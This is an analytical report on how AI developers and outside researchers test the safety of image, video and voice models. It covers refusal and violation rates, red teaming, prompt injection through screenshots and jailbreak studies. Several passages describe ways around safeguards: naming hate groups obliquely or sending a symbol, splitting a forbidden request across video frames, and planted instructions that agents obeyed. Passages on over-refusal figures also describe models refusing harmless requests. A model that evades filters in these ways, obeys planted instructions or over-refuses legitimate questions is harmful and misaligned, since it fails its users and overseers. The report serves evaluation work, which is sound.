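In medicine, one problem was that GPT-4V could confuse left and right on scans. Doctors read a scan as though the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image shows the left side of the body. A model might therefore name the correct disease but place it in the wrong lung, and a test that scored only the name of the disease would count the answer as correct.

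In chemistry, the model gave instructions for making isotonitazene, a dangerous synthetic opioid, but they contained mistakes. OpenAI pointed out that such mistakes limit the model's usefulness to criminals, but they are a poor safeguard because developers normally try to remove them from the next model. The model also correctly identified some poisonous mushrooms, although OpenAI judged it too unreliable for this purpose. Occasional correct answers could be more dangerous than none, because they may lead someone to trust a wrong one.

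The findings on hate symbols are more specific to images. GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but users could sometimes avoid a refusal by using a lesser-known name or a symbol. It identified the historical meaning of the Templar cross but not its current use by American hate groups. When a user supplied a picture of certain hate figures or groups without naming them, the model sometimes wrote songs or poems praising them.

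These failures suggest that the model's refusals depended partly on familiar names, which a user can leave out by sending a picture. OpenAI added refusals for some obviously harmful cases but acknowledged that it had not covered them all. Banning certain symbols outright could make the model refuse legitimate requests, such as a student's question about a medieval cross.

The experts also found that early versions of GPT-4V stereotyped people. When a user asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on her weight.

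Testers also found a problem unrelated to forbidden content, which was that the order of images could affect the model's answers. When they uploaded the flags of two states and asked where to move, the model favoured whichever flag came first. This is harmless with flags, but the same weakness could affect a user who uploads photographs of two moles and asks which one a doctor should examine. OpenAI expected many more such problems to emerge once the model was widely used.

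### What Google's image safety figure means

Google runs an automated test called "image to text safety". The model receives prompts that include images and replies in text, and a program checks whether the replies break Google's content rules, including those on hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. Google then publishes the difference between the new model's result and an earlier model's.

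Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that two versions of the model broke the rules for images more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash. The increase was 9.6% for the April 2025 preview and 12.9% for the version that Google later made generally available.

Google has published the same kind of figure for later models. Google and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) marks improvements in green and regressions in red but doesn't define the sign in words. If the sign means the same as in the 2.5 Flash card, the −0.33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is a slight improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) labels the safety rows "lower is better" and gives the changes in percentage points.

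| Model | Compared with | Change in text violations (points) | Change in image violations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | +9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general release | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | No change |

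The row for Gemini 3 Pro shows why images need their own test. The model broke the rules much less often than its predecessor on text and slightly more often on images. Someone who saw only the text result would have assumed that safety had improved for both.

Google attributes the large increases in Gemini 2.5 Flash to its work on making the model follow instructions, and says new models were more likely to answer prompts that older ones may have wrongly refused. The general release improved by 33.5 points on a test of following instructions safely. A model that follows instructions more closely is more useful for legitimate requests, but it may also comply more often with harmful ones. Google's explanation doesn't show why the increase was larger for images than for text.

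Google staff also reviewed the replies that the program had flagged. They concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms or "not egregious", and that the real ones mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often in fiction. Google does not say how many were false alarms, so the model may hardly have become worse, or it may have been writing noticeably more hateful or sexual material, even if none of it was extreme.

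### Why the starting rate matters

Readers can't tell how safe a model is from a change in its violation rate unless they also know the starting rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model breaks the rules on 0.50% of image prompts and its successor on 0.17%. The change is −0.33 percentage points, and the successor has eliminated about two thirds of the violations. If another model's rate is 40.33% and its successor's is 40.00%, the change is also −0.33 points, but the improvement is trivial. On 100,000 image prompts, the first successor would break the rules 170 times and the second 40,000 times.

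The same problem affects the regressions. An increase of 9.6 points could mean that the violation rate rose from 1% to 10.6%, which is more than ten times as many violations, or from 50% to 59.6%, which is about a fifth more.

A large increase does imply a minimum violation rate, because the earlier model's rate can't be below zero. If Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 12.9 points above its predecessor's, the program must have flagged at least 12.9% of its replies to the image prompts, and by the same reasoning at least 3.1% of Gemini 3 Pro's. These minimums include false alarms, and the prompts may be much more provocative than ordinary ones, so the minimums don't show how often the models produce violations in daily use.

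Readers also can't work out the missing rate by adding up changes from successive cards. Google warns that it keeps revising the tests, so the results in one card are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. For example, the +3.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and the −0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro don't establish that the newer model is 2.77 points worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could solve most of this problem by publishing both models' violation rates beside the change.

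Google's Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decision for Gemini 2.5 Flash after reviewing separate "assurance evaluations", so the figure was also not the main basis for release. Evaluators outside the development team ran these tests and kept the prompts secret from the developers. The tests covered risks specific to each modality, and the evaluators found that the model's content safety was similar to Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

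This result is somewhat reassuring, because the evaluators were more independent and the developers could not train for the prompts. But it is hard to reconcile with the 12.9-point increase on the automated image test. The automated program may have raised many false alarms, the two sets of prompts may have differed, or "similar" may allow for a fairly large difference. Google published no numbers from the assurance evaluations, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

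The newer cards have a similar gap. Google reports that specialist teams tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash by hand and that both met its child safety thresholds for launch, but it doesn't publish the thresholds or the scores. Unlike GPT-4V's card, these cards include a measure of unjustified refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash was 0.84 points worse than its predecessor on this measure, so its unchanged image result did not come with fewer unnecessary refusals overall.

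### What xAI measured for images

Grok 4.20 accepts images, but xAI reports only general refusal results and does not say whether any of the forbidden requests included a picture. Readers therefore can't tell whether Grok refuses a request made with a picture as reliably as a typed one.

xAI did measure how well the model understands scientific images. On a test of interpreting figures from biology papers, Grok 4.20 scored 66%, compared with 29% for Grok 4 and 77% for humans. xAI attributes the improvement to multimodal training. A model that reads images this much better may also understand forbidden requests that an earlier model would have misread. Refusal results from Grok 4 would therefore be a poor substitute for new image tests, even if xAI had published them.

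Safety results for one model may not hold for the next. GPT-4V sometimes failed to read small labels or symbols, which accidentally prevented it from acting on their content. When a developer fixes such errors, the new model may comply with requests that the old one couldn't interpret. A test that records only whether the model gave a harmful answer would count the old model's errors as safe behaviour. It's better to record refusals and misunderstandings separately, as OpenAI could do for identification by measuring both refusal and accuracy.

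### Prompt injection through screenshots

In OpenAI's screenshot tests for GPT-4V, the user asked for something forbidden, so the model could pass by recognising harmful content. The tests don't cover prompt injection, where the planted instruction can be as ordinary as "choose express delivery". OCR would read that instruction correctly, and a content filter wouldn't flag it.

xAI reports that prompt injections against Grok 4.20 succeeded 33% of the time on AgentDojo, a general test of agents. xAI doesn't describe this as a test of screenshots, so the rate for instructions in images could be higher or lower.

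Even so, 33% is high for a model that can act on a user's behalf. If an agent encountered five planted instructions and each had an independent 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.67⁵, or about 86%. At 1% per attempt, it would be about 5%. Most web pages contain no planted instructions, so an ordinary user's risk is much lower. But an attacker can put instructions where agents are likely to go, such as in product reviews, and try many wordings.

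Models are quickly getting better at using computers. Google DeepMind reports in its model card that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 47.9% on OSWorld-2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 33.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The card gives no rate for prompt injection. That rate would be useful beside the capability score, because a more capable agent can complete more of an attacker's tasks as well as its user's.

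### How little the cards report on video

Google publishes more about how well its models understand video than about how safely they respond to it. It recommends Gemini 3.7 Flash for "complex video reasoning", and the model scored 85.4% on LVBench, a test of understanding long videos. But the content safety results in its model card cover text, several languages and images, with no row for video. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro have no row for video either.

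The table below shows which 2026 models accept images and video, and what their developers' cards report about safety for each. "Change only" means Google gives the change in violation rate from an earlier model, but not the rate itself.

| Model | Accepts images | Image safety results | Accepts video | Video safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Change only | Yes | None |
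| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Yes | Change only | Yes | None |
| Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026 card) | Yes | None | Yes | None |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | Yes | No separate card | Yes | No separate card |
| Grok 4.20 | Yes | None | Through a tool on x.com | None |

The entry for the three Gemini 4 models is current as of late November 2026, when Google DeepMind listed a model card for Gemini 4 Argon but not for the other two. The longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) organises its chapters on misuse by danger, with separate assessments for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This structure suits a framework for severe harm, but readers also need results for each type of input to tell whether images or video make a particular danger worse.

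Grok handles video differently from Gemini. Grok 4.20 itself takes text and images, but on xAI's website and x.com it can use a tool to analyse videos posted on x.com. Its safety with video presumably depends partly on what the tool passes to the model. If the tool leaves out a threatening gesture, for example, Grok cannot respond to it. A useful safety test would have to cover the tool and the model together.

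Image tests provide some evidence about video, because some models receive a video as a series of still frames. A model that refuses a forbidden request in a screenshot may well refuse it when the screenshot appears in a video. But a video can convey something that no single frame does. A week of doorbell recordings, for example, could reveal when a neighbour's house is empty. Someone could also spread a forbidden request across several frames, with one word in each, so that a filter checking the frames separately would find nothing.

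Developers could test for this by extending OpenAI's method from 2023. They could present the same forbidden request as typed text, in a single image, across several frames, and with the crucial word in the soundtrack, and publish the refusal rate for each version. Differences between the rates would show whether users could get around the existing rules by using video. Developers would also need to measure over-refusal with harmless requests, such as a request to summarise a news report that contains violent footage.

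Video input raises another issue when the model can also produce video. Gemini Omni Flash, which Google introduced in May 2026, accepts text, images, audio and video and can edit a video through conversation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes automated tests and red teaming by people outside the development team. It covers both deliberate misuse and accidental harm during ordinary use, but it gives no safety figures, so readers cannot tell how the model performed.

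Google said it would publish results on the model's capabilities, such as video editing, when it released the model to developers and businesses, but it made no such promise about safety results. Later versions may also accept different inputs. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, that version takes text, images and video but not audio. Safety results for one version may therefore not cover an input that a similarly named version accepts.

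According to the Omni Flash card, the model can change what people say in a video that a user uploads, but Google has withheld this ability "for now" while it works out how to offer it safely. The ability would make it easy to show a real person saying something they never said. Google labels the model's output with SynthID, a digital watermark for identifying AI-generated content, but evidently did not consider the watermark and its filters sufficient for altered speech.

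## Pre-release tests of voice input

Much of the early evidence on voice safety comes from written tests that a computer read aloud. OpenAI used them in 2024 for GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, and judged transcripts of the replies. For GPT-Live in 2026, it built new tests around the ways people use voice, partly from recordings of real users. Advanced Voice Mode had done well on the 2024 tests but did badly on some of the new ones, so the earlier tests had left out a lot.

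### How people tested GPT-4o

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They worked in four phases between early March and late June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | Input | Output | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | One turn |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | One or several turns |
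| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Several turns |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Several turns, in real time |

Testers used an internal tool for the first three phases and talked to the model through ChatGPT's iPhone app, as customers would, only in the last. By then they were testing final release candidates, so OpenAI had little time to fix problems that appear only in live conversation, such as those caused by a user talking over the model.

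OpenAI turned many of the testers' findings into scored tests. It also reused some of their material with a range of voices to check that its fixes worked more widely.

### Written tests turned into speech

OpenAI tested how GPT-4o handled forbidden spoken requests by converting prompts from its existing text safety tests into speech with Voice Engine, its own speech synthesiser. A classifier designed for text then judged transcripts of the model's spoken answers.

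This method takes little work, and it allows a direct comparison because the same requests exist in both text and audio. GPT-4o's replies were safe 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so the difference could be a real weakness or just chance. The model avoided over-refusal about equally often, scoring 0.81 in text and 0.82 in audio.

OpenAI concluded that the model's training to refuse written requests had carried over to speech. The scores support this for requests in a clear, synthetic voice. The model was also not noticeably more likely to refuse harmless questions in speech than in text, where it already refused nearly one in five.

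### What a transcript leaves out

Scoring a transcript, like filtering one, misses the model's tone of voice. OpenAI acknowledged that a transcript also leaves out background noises, sound effects and sudden changes of voice in the model's output.

The human testers heard that GPT-4o sometimes had a non-native accent when it spoke a language other than English. This problem is fairly mild, but it would not appear in a transcript, so some of the testing has to involve listening.

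Synthetic speech is also unrealistically clean. A real user may be whispering, crying or standing next to a television, and OpenAI warned that intonation, background noise and several people talking at once could all change the model's behaviour. The synthesiser can also make mistakes. If it mispronounces the crucial word in a forbidden request, the model may misinterpret the request and give a harmless answer.

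OpenAI checked whether the speaker's voice affected GPT-4o's results. It generated prompts in three of its own preset voices and in 27 voices based on samples from English speakers in many countries. GPT-4o did marginally worse with the 27 voices on tests of knowledge and common sense, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and its refusals did not vary with the voice. This is useful evidence against a large gap between English accents, but it is of little use for judging other languages, and synthesised speech may lack some of the features that make real accents hard to understand.

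A bigger gap was that OpenAI published no score for audio with background noise, echoes or interruptions. These seemed to make GPT-4o less safe, and they are common when people use a phone in a kitchen or on a bus. The 93% therefore applies to the conditions in which the model was least likely to fail.

A simple test would be to play the same forbidden requests as clean recordings, with a television in the background, with an echo, and with an interruption halfway through the model's answer. Comparing the results would show how much these conditions weaken the model's safeguards.

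### Naming and judging the speaker

Some requests make sense only with a recording, so OpenAI had to write new tests for them. One tested whether GPT-4o would identify people from their voices. OpenAI trained it to refuse unless the recording itself makes clear who is speaking. The model could still identify the source of a famous line, so it should name Abraham Lincoln when a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", but decline to name a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence.

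An early version of the model refused when it should have 83% of the time, and the released version did so 98% of the time. Correct handling of permitted requests also rose, from 70% to 83%, though the released version still got about one in six of them wrong.

OpenAI didn't report how accurately GPT-4o could recognise voices, though it had measured both refusals and accuracy for photographs of people. Accuracy matters because the 2% of cases in which the model fails to refuse are a much greater threat to privacy if it names the right person than if it guesses at random.

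OpenAI also tested whether the model followed its rules on drawing conclusions about speakers. The model was supposed to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence but give a hedged answer about their accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%.

This score combines two opposite kinds of mistake. The remaining 16% might be mostly guesses about people's religion or criminal history, which could do real harm, or mostly refusals to identify a Scottish accent. Separate scores would have shown how common each kind of mistake was.

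### When the model copied the user

In testing, GPT-4o occasionally began to speak in the user's voice, probably because the model generates sound by continuing a sequence that includes that voice. OpenAI tried to prevent this in training by giving the model a sample of an approved voice in its standing instructions and rewarding replies in that voice.

Training did not eliminate the problem, so OpenAI also relied on a classifier that checks the sound as the model generates it and cuts off any voice other than the preset one. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice. The test recordings included other preset voices, real people, and the model copying a voice from the prompt.

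The classifier also raised false alarms. Its precision in the test was 96% in English and 95% in other languages, so about one in 25 alarms in English and one in 20 in other languages were false. The share could be much higher in daily use, where imitation is rare.

Suppose the test had used 1,000 imitations and 1,000 normal clips. Catching all the imitations with 96% precision would mean about 42 false alarms, or 4.2% of the normal clips. If only one real conversation in 10,000 contained an imitation, the same classifier would wrongly cut off about 420 conversations for each one it correctly stopped. OpenAI doesn't publish the mix of clips. The true false alarm rate is probably far lower, because a product that failed this often would be very annoying. But OpenAI did acknowledge disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary.

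This classifier is still one of the more convincing safeguards in the GPT-4o card. Its task is simple, it works on the sound itself, and a false alarm usually only ends the user's call. The task is more complicated now that businesses can request custom voices for GPT-Live-1, since the list of approved voices is no longer short and fixed.

### The new tests for GPT-Live

OpenAI made two sets of spoken tests for GPT-Live. The first came from conversations that users had agreed to share. OpenAI removed personal information and chose cases related to the weaknesses of Advanced Voice Mode. For the second set, it generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them into speech.

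The scores below are for the full-size models, with 1.00 as the best possible result.

| Category | Real prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
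| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The smaller version of Advanced Voice Mode had the lowest score on either set, 0.47 on synthetic prompts about mental health. Its replacement, GPT-Live-1 mini, which is the default for free ChatGPT users, scored 0.81.

The real recordings may have tested less of the voice system than the synthetic ones did. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's response and evaluated it. If the model received only the transcript, the test left out the user's tone and any background noise. OpenAI says explicitly that it used audio as the input for the synthetic set, but those conversations were invented.

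### How to read the 0.63

Advanced Voice Mode, which millions of people were using at the time, scored 0.63 on synthetic requests for help with illicit behaviour, meaning it fell short on 37 out of every 100. The product had not necessarily become less safe since 2024, when GPT-4o scored 0.93.

The two figures come from different tests. In 2024, OpenAI converted its existing text tests to audio, and these covered its content rules in general. The 0.63 figure covers one category, and OpenAI concentrated the new prompts on areas where it expected its existing models to struggle. OpenAI also ran the newer test on the latest version of Advanced Voice Mode, which may differ from the 2024 model, and may have graded the answers differently.

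The score of 0.63 does not mean that the product mishandled 37% of illicit requests in daily use. OpenAI says that similar tests of its text model GPT-5.1 focus on conversations close to a "worst case", and that it measures live traffic separately to find out how common problems are. It published no such measurements in the GPT-Live card.

The number of failures in real use depends on how often people make requests this difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users make 100 million spoken requests a week and one in 100,000 is as hard as the test prompts. Of those 1,000 hard requests a week, Advanced Voice Mode would mishandle 370 and GPT-Live-1 would mishandle 30.

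The 0.63 score shows that a widely used product handled one group of spoken requests badly. Outsiders could not tell this from the good 2024 average. OpenAI may have known about some of these failures earlier, since it drew on its experience with Advanced Voice Mode when it designed the tests.

The improvement may also be overstated. If a developer builds a test from the old model's mistakes, a new model will tend to look better even if it isn't. For example, if two models each mishandle 5% of requests and their mistakes are unrelated, a test made up entirely of the first model's mistakes will give the first model 0% and the second about 95%.

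OpenAI's tests are much less extreme than this. Advanced Voice Mode, for example, scored 0.96 on real prompts about sexual content. The problem should also be smaller for the synthetic set, because OpenAI aimed it at weak areas and not at individual failures. On illicit requests, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on both the synthetic set and real prompts, up from its predecessor's 0.63 and 0.74. It is very probably better at refusing these requests than its predecessor, though the improvement may be smaller than the difference in scores.

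### The weaker result on emotional reliance

The score for emotional reliance on real prompts, by contrast, fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The shortfall from a perfect score grew by half, from 12 in 100 to 18 in 100. OpenAI describes this drop as statistically insignificant.

A drop can be statistically insignificant because it is small or because the test used too few prompts. If OpenAI marked each answer as a pass or a fail and treated the two models' results as independent samples, a drop of this size would be significant with at least about 270 prompts, so the set was probably smaller than that. With 100 prompts, the data would be compatible with anything from a true drop of 16 points to a gain of 4. The result therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-Live-1 is safe on this measure, and only weak evidence that it got worse.

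The drop is worth taking seriously for two further reasons. OpenAI chose the prompts around the old model's weak spots, which should have helped the new model, and the conversations came from real people. On synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.72 to 0.91, but OpenAI warns that good results there "may not translate to production behavior". Real conversations often have a longer history, more ambiguity, and users who keep pushing the model in the same direction. Emotional reliance seems especially likely to develop in such conversations.

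A score based on the model's words may also miss part of what makes people attached to it, because the same words could have quite a different effect if they sound affectionate. During early testing of GPT-4o, which has a human-like voice, OpenAI noticed users saying things to it like "This is our last day together." GPT-Live is better than GPT-4o at the pauses and timing of ordinary conversation.

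### Red teaming without the safety net

OpenAI's red teamers tested GPT-Live without the monitors and filters in the finished product. They ran the first round before the model had any safety training, to get a baseline, and two more as OpenAI improved the safeguards. The early results led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The model already complied by default with OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation.

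Removing the outer safeguards makes sense because a filter can hide a weakness in the model. If the filter blocks a bad reply, the tester may never learn that the model produced it. The weakness would then surface only when someone got around the filter.

But people use the model and its monitors together, so developers need to test the whole system too. Suppose the model gives a bad reply to 3 in 100 hard requests, and the monitors miss one bad reply in ten. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, users get a bad reply to 3 in 1,000 hard requests. If the same slang confuses both the model and the monitors, the rate could be almost 3 in 100. OpenAI reports no miss rate for the monitors and doesn't say whether they were running during its scored tests.

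After the final rounds of red teaming, OpenAI concluded that its fixes were "robust". Emotional reliance was one of its priorities, but it was the lowest of GPT-Live-1's six scores on real prompts. Both results can be true, since the red teamers and the scored test may have used different conversations. The score is more informative because it gives a number.

The GPT-Live card has more detail on harmful content than the GPT-4o card, and less on risks that exist only in sound.

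| Subject | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-Live, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Overall score for text and audio | Scores by category, on two sets |
| Over-refusal | Score | No score |
| Identifying speakers | Scores | Red teaming, no score |
| Guesses about speakers | Score | Red teaming, no score |
| Imitating voices | Classifier's precision and recall | Red teaming, no score |
| Different accents | Comparison of 30 voices | No results |
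| Noise and distortion | Anecdotal evidence | Red teaming, no score |
| Emotional reliance | Observations from testing | Scores on two sets |

OpenAI may well have measured more than it published. But without an over-refusal score, readers can't tell whether GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for illicit behaviour partly by refusing harmless questions about drugs or locks more often. The lack of accent results is also a step backwards from GPT-4o, whose results don't necessarily apply to GPT-Live because it is a new model.

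OpenAI also had red teamers test "child-coded" voices, which sound like a child's. A model might need to answer a question about alcohol differently if the speaker sounds like a child, and no typed test can measure whether it does. OpenAI doesn't report how often GPT-Live identified these voices, or how often it misidentified an adult as a child.

### Stopping a reply while the model is speaking

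In Advanced Voice Mode, the pause between turns was a convenient time for a safety check. GPT-Live doesn't have that pause, because it no longer uses the small model that decided when the user had finished speaking, as OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026). Its safeguards therefore have to work continuously.

OpenAI checks both the user's speech and the model's reply during the conversation. If the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can redirect or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help in on-screen text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

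This range of responses is valuable because ending the conversation is sometimes wrong. Someone who mentions suicide may need it to continue, with a phone number on the screen, unlike someone seeking instructions for a weapon. GPT-4o's safeguards were blunter. OpenAI ran a filter over transcripts of the user's and the model's speech, and blocked the output for certain serious categories. It also blocked replies to erotic or violent requests.

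Interrupting works best against harmful answers that take a long time to say. At about 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, a check that reacts after two seconds lets through five words. Five words of a drug recipe are useless without the rest. But if a user asks whether it's safe to mix two cleaning products and the harmful answer is "yes", the user hears it before any monitor can react. For short answers, almost all the protection has to come from the model's training or from a check on the question before the model answers.

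OpenAI hasn't published how quickly GPT-Live's checks react. The reaction time, the share of bad replies the checks miss and the number of harmless calls they interrupt would together show how much protection the checks add. OpenAI did publish some of this information for the 2024 classifier that detects the wrong voice, so it is possible to measure a live safeguard and report the result.

### Newer voice models

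The July scores are for an older model than the one many subscribers now have. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), ChatGPT's Plus and Pro users have had GPT-Live-1.1 since October 15, and OpenAI opened it to outside developers on November 20, Beijing time. OpenAI lists a separate system card for the new version.

凤凰网 reports that GPT-Live-1.1 recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. Both changes could affect its safety, so it needs its own tests. Someone could try to get around a rule by spelling out a forbidden word, and the model might now understand letters it would previously have misheard. Better instruction-following can also make a model less safe, as Google found when Gemini 2.5 Flash broke its content rules more often than the model before it.

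Google covers several audio models in each card. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.8 Audio, updated in September 2026, includes two models for live conversation and two that convert text into speech. The two types need different safety tests. A model that only reads text aloud can't identify a speaker or misjudge a noisy recording, but someone could use it to make a convincing fake voice message.

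Google's model cards for some of its audio models refer readers to another model's card for some information. In its card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which handles real-time voice and video, Google DeepMind (2026) reports carrying out safety evaluations and red teaming, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's known limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) refers to the same card for its safety policies.

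It is reasonable for models to share policies, because a rule against helping with violence should apply whether the request is typed or spoken. Their limitations are more likely to differ. Gemini 3 Pro answers in text, so it can't unintentionally imitate the user's voice or interrupt someone who is asking for help.

Google also still converts written tests into speech. To measure how well Gemini 3.1 Flash Live could complete multi-step travel bookings, Google DeepMind synthesised audio for each prompt of a text benchmark and kept the original scoring method. This method loses little when testing whether a model books the right flight, because the words contain nearly everything the model needs, but it would be a poor way to test whether the model notices that a caller is frightened.

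## Outside experiments that vary only the form of the request

Researchers outside the AI companies can test whether an image or a voice weakens a model's safeguards by making the same request in different forms. If nothing else changes, any difference in the answers comes from the form or from chance. OpenAI made one such comparison for GPT-4o, between text and synthetic speech. The outside studies cover many companies' models, and most of them, unlike OpenAI's comparison, include the number of prompts.

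### Four leading models with and without an image

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Alibaba's Qwen Omni on 363 scenarios that experienced red teamers had written to draw out harmful answers. Each scenario had versions with and without an image, in both English and Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, without knowing which model had written them or whether the prompt included an image.

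The researchers counted any rating above 1 as a successful attack. By this measure, attacks succeeded in 26.0% of ratings for text alone and 24.4% for text with an image. In their statistical analysis, the researchers found no credible overall effect of modality. The table gives the success rates for each model.

| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
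|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

Pixtral Large showed the clearest difference and was safer with images. Across both languages, the odds of a successful attack against it were 1.77 times as high with text alone as with images (95% credible interval 1.42 to 2.20). The other three models showed no credible difference in English, but all four models showed one in Spanish, although the raw gaps there were only 1.5 to 2.6 points.

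An earlier English study by two of the same researchers tested the same scenarios on GPT-5's predecessor, GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time with text alone and 8.4% with an image. GPT-5 is therefore better than GPT-4o at resisting text attacks but worse at resisting attacks with images, and the average success rate in English barely changed, from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 18.1% for GPT-5. The exact changes are uncertain because the two studies were rated separately, but the 22-point gap between text and image attacks on GPT-4o disappeared in GPT-5.

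This study changed more than the form of the request. In 211 of the 363 pairs, the image version combined harmful text with a harmless picture. In the others, the picture itself contained the text or showed something harmful, so the typed words had to change too. The study provides good evidence about whether image prompts as a group are more dangerous than text prompts, but it can't isolate the effect of adding a picture while keeping the words the same.

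### Why separate scores for text and images can mislead

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) gives scores for text and for images. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on standard tests and under jailbreak attempts.

| Model | Standard, text | Standard, images | Jailbreaks, text | Jailbreaks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 54.3 | 97.2 |
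| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 82.5 | 41.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 83.3 | 33.4 | 78.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 68.0 | 46.4 | 68.3 |

Every model scored much safer against jailbreaks with images than with text. The two sets of scores come from different prompts and different jailbreaks, so the image attacks may have been weaker. The scores are more useful for comparing models within a column, and GPT-5.2 leads in all four.

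The choice of prompts matters even within a column. The standard text score averages five benchmarks with a little over 1,000 prompts in total, and three of the five contributed only 100 each. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on one of those three, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. Ma and colleagues also used a Qwen model to remove easy prompts from these three sets, which may have left prompts that are unusually hard for Qwen3-VL, a model from the same family. Another Qwen model, Qwen3Guard, judged the answers on four of the five benchmarks.

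### What a harmless picture does

A stricter test keeps the request's wording and adds an unrelated picture. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, did this in October with 313 harmful requests and five models. GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of the requests as plain text and with none when a harmless, unrelated picture was added. The difference is four answers, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the other models also had low compliance in both conditions.

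Images that people had designed as jailbreaks did raise compliance substantially. The researchers tried to isolate the properties responsible, but could isolate only one, and only on one model. Qwen3-VL-8B complied about 12 percentage points less often (95% interval 6 to 17) when the scenes in the image were unrelated to the request. The other four models showed no significant difference.

These tests could hardly detect whether a picture makes a model more cautious, because a model that already refuses 99% of harmful requests has almost no room to refuse more. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by also including harmless requests that sound risky. The researchers sent 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests to 17 open models, with and without a plain white image. Some models ran both with and without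 step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 22 configurations. Another AI model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether each answer was a refusal.

The white image clearly changed the willingness to refuse in 17 of the 22 configurations. Ten became stricter and seven became looser. These four examples show how large the changes could be:

| Model | Harmless refused, text | Harmless refused, white image | Harmful refused, text | Harmful refused, white image |
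|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3% | 77.6% | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 50.8% | 27.8% | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B ("Clean" version) | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% |

The two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B moved in opposite directions, so even closely related models can react differently to the same image.

Zhang and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two things that a refusal rate mixes together. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

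separation: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

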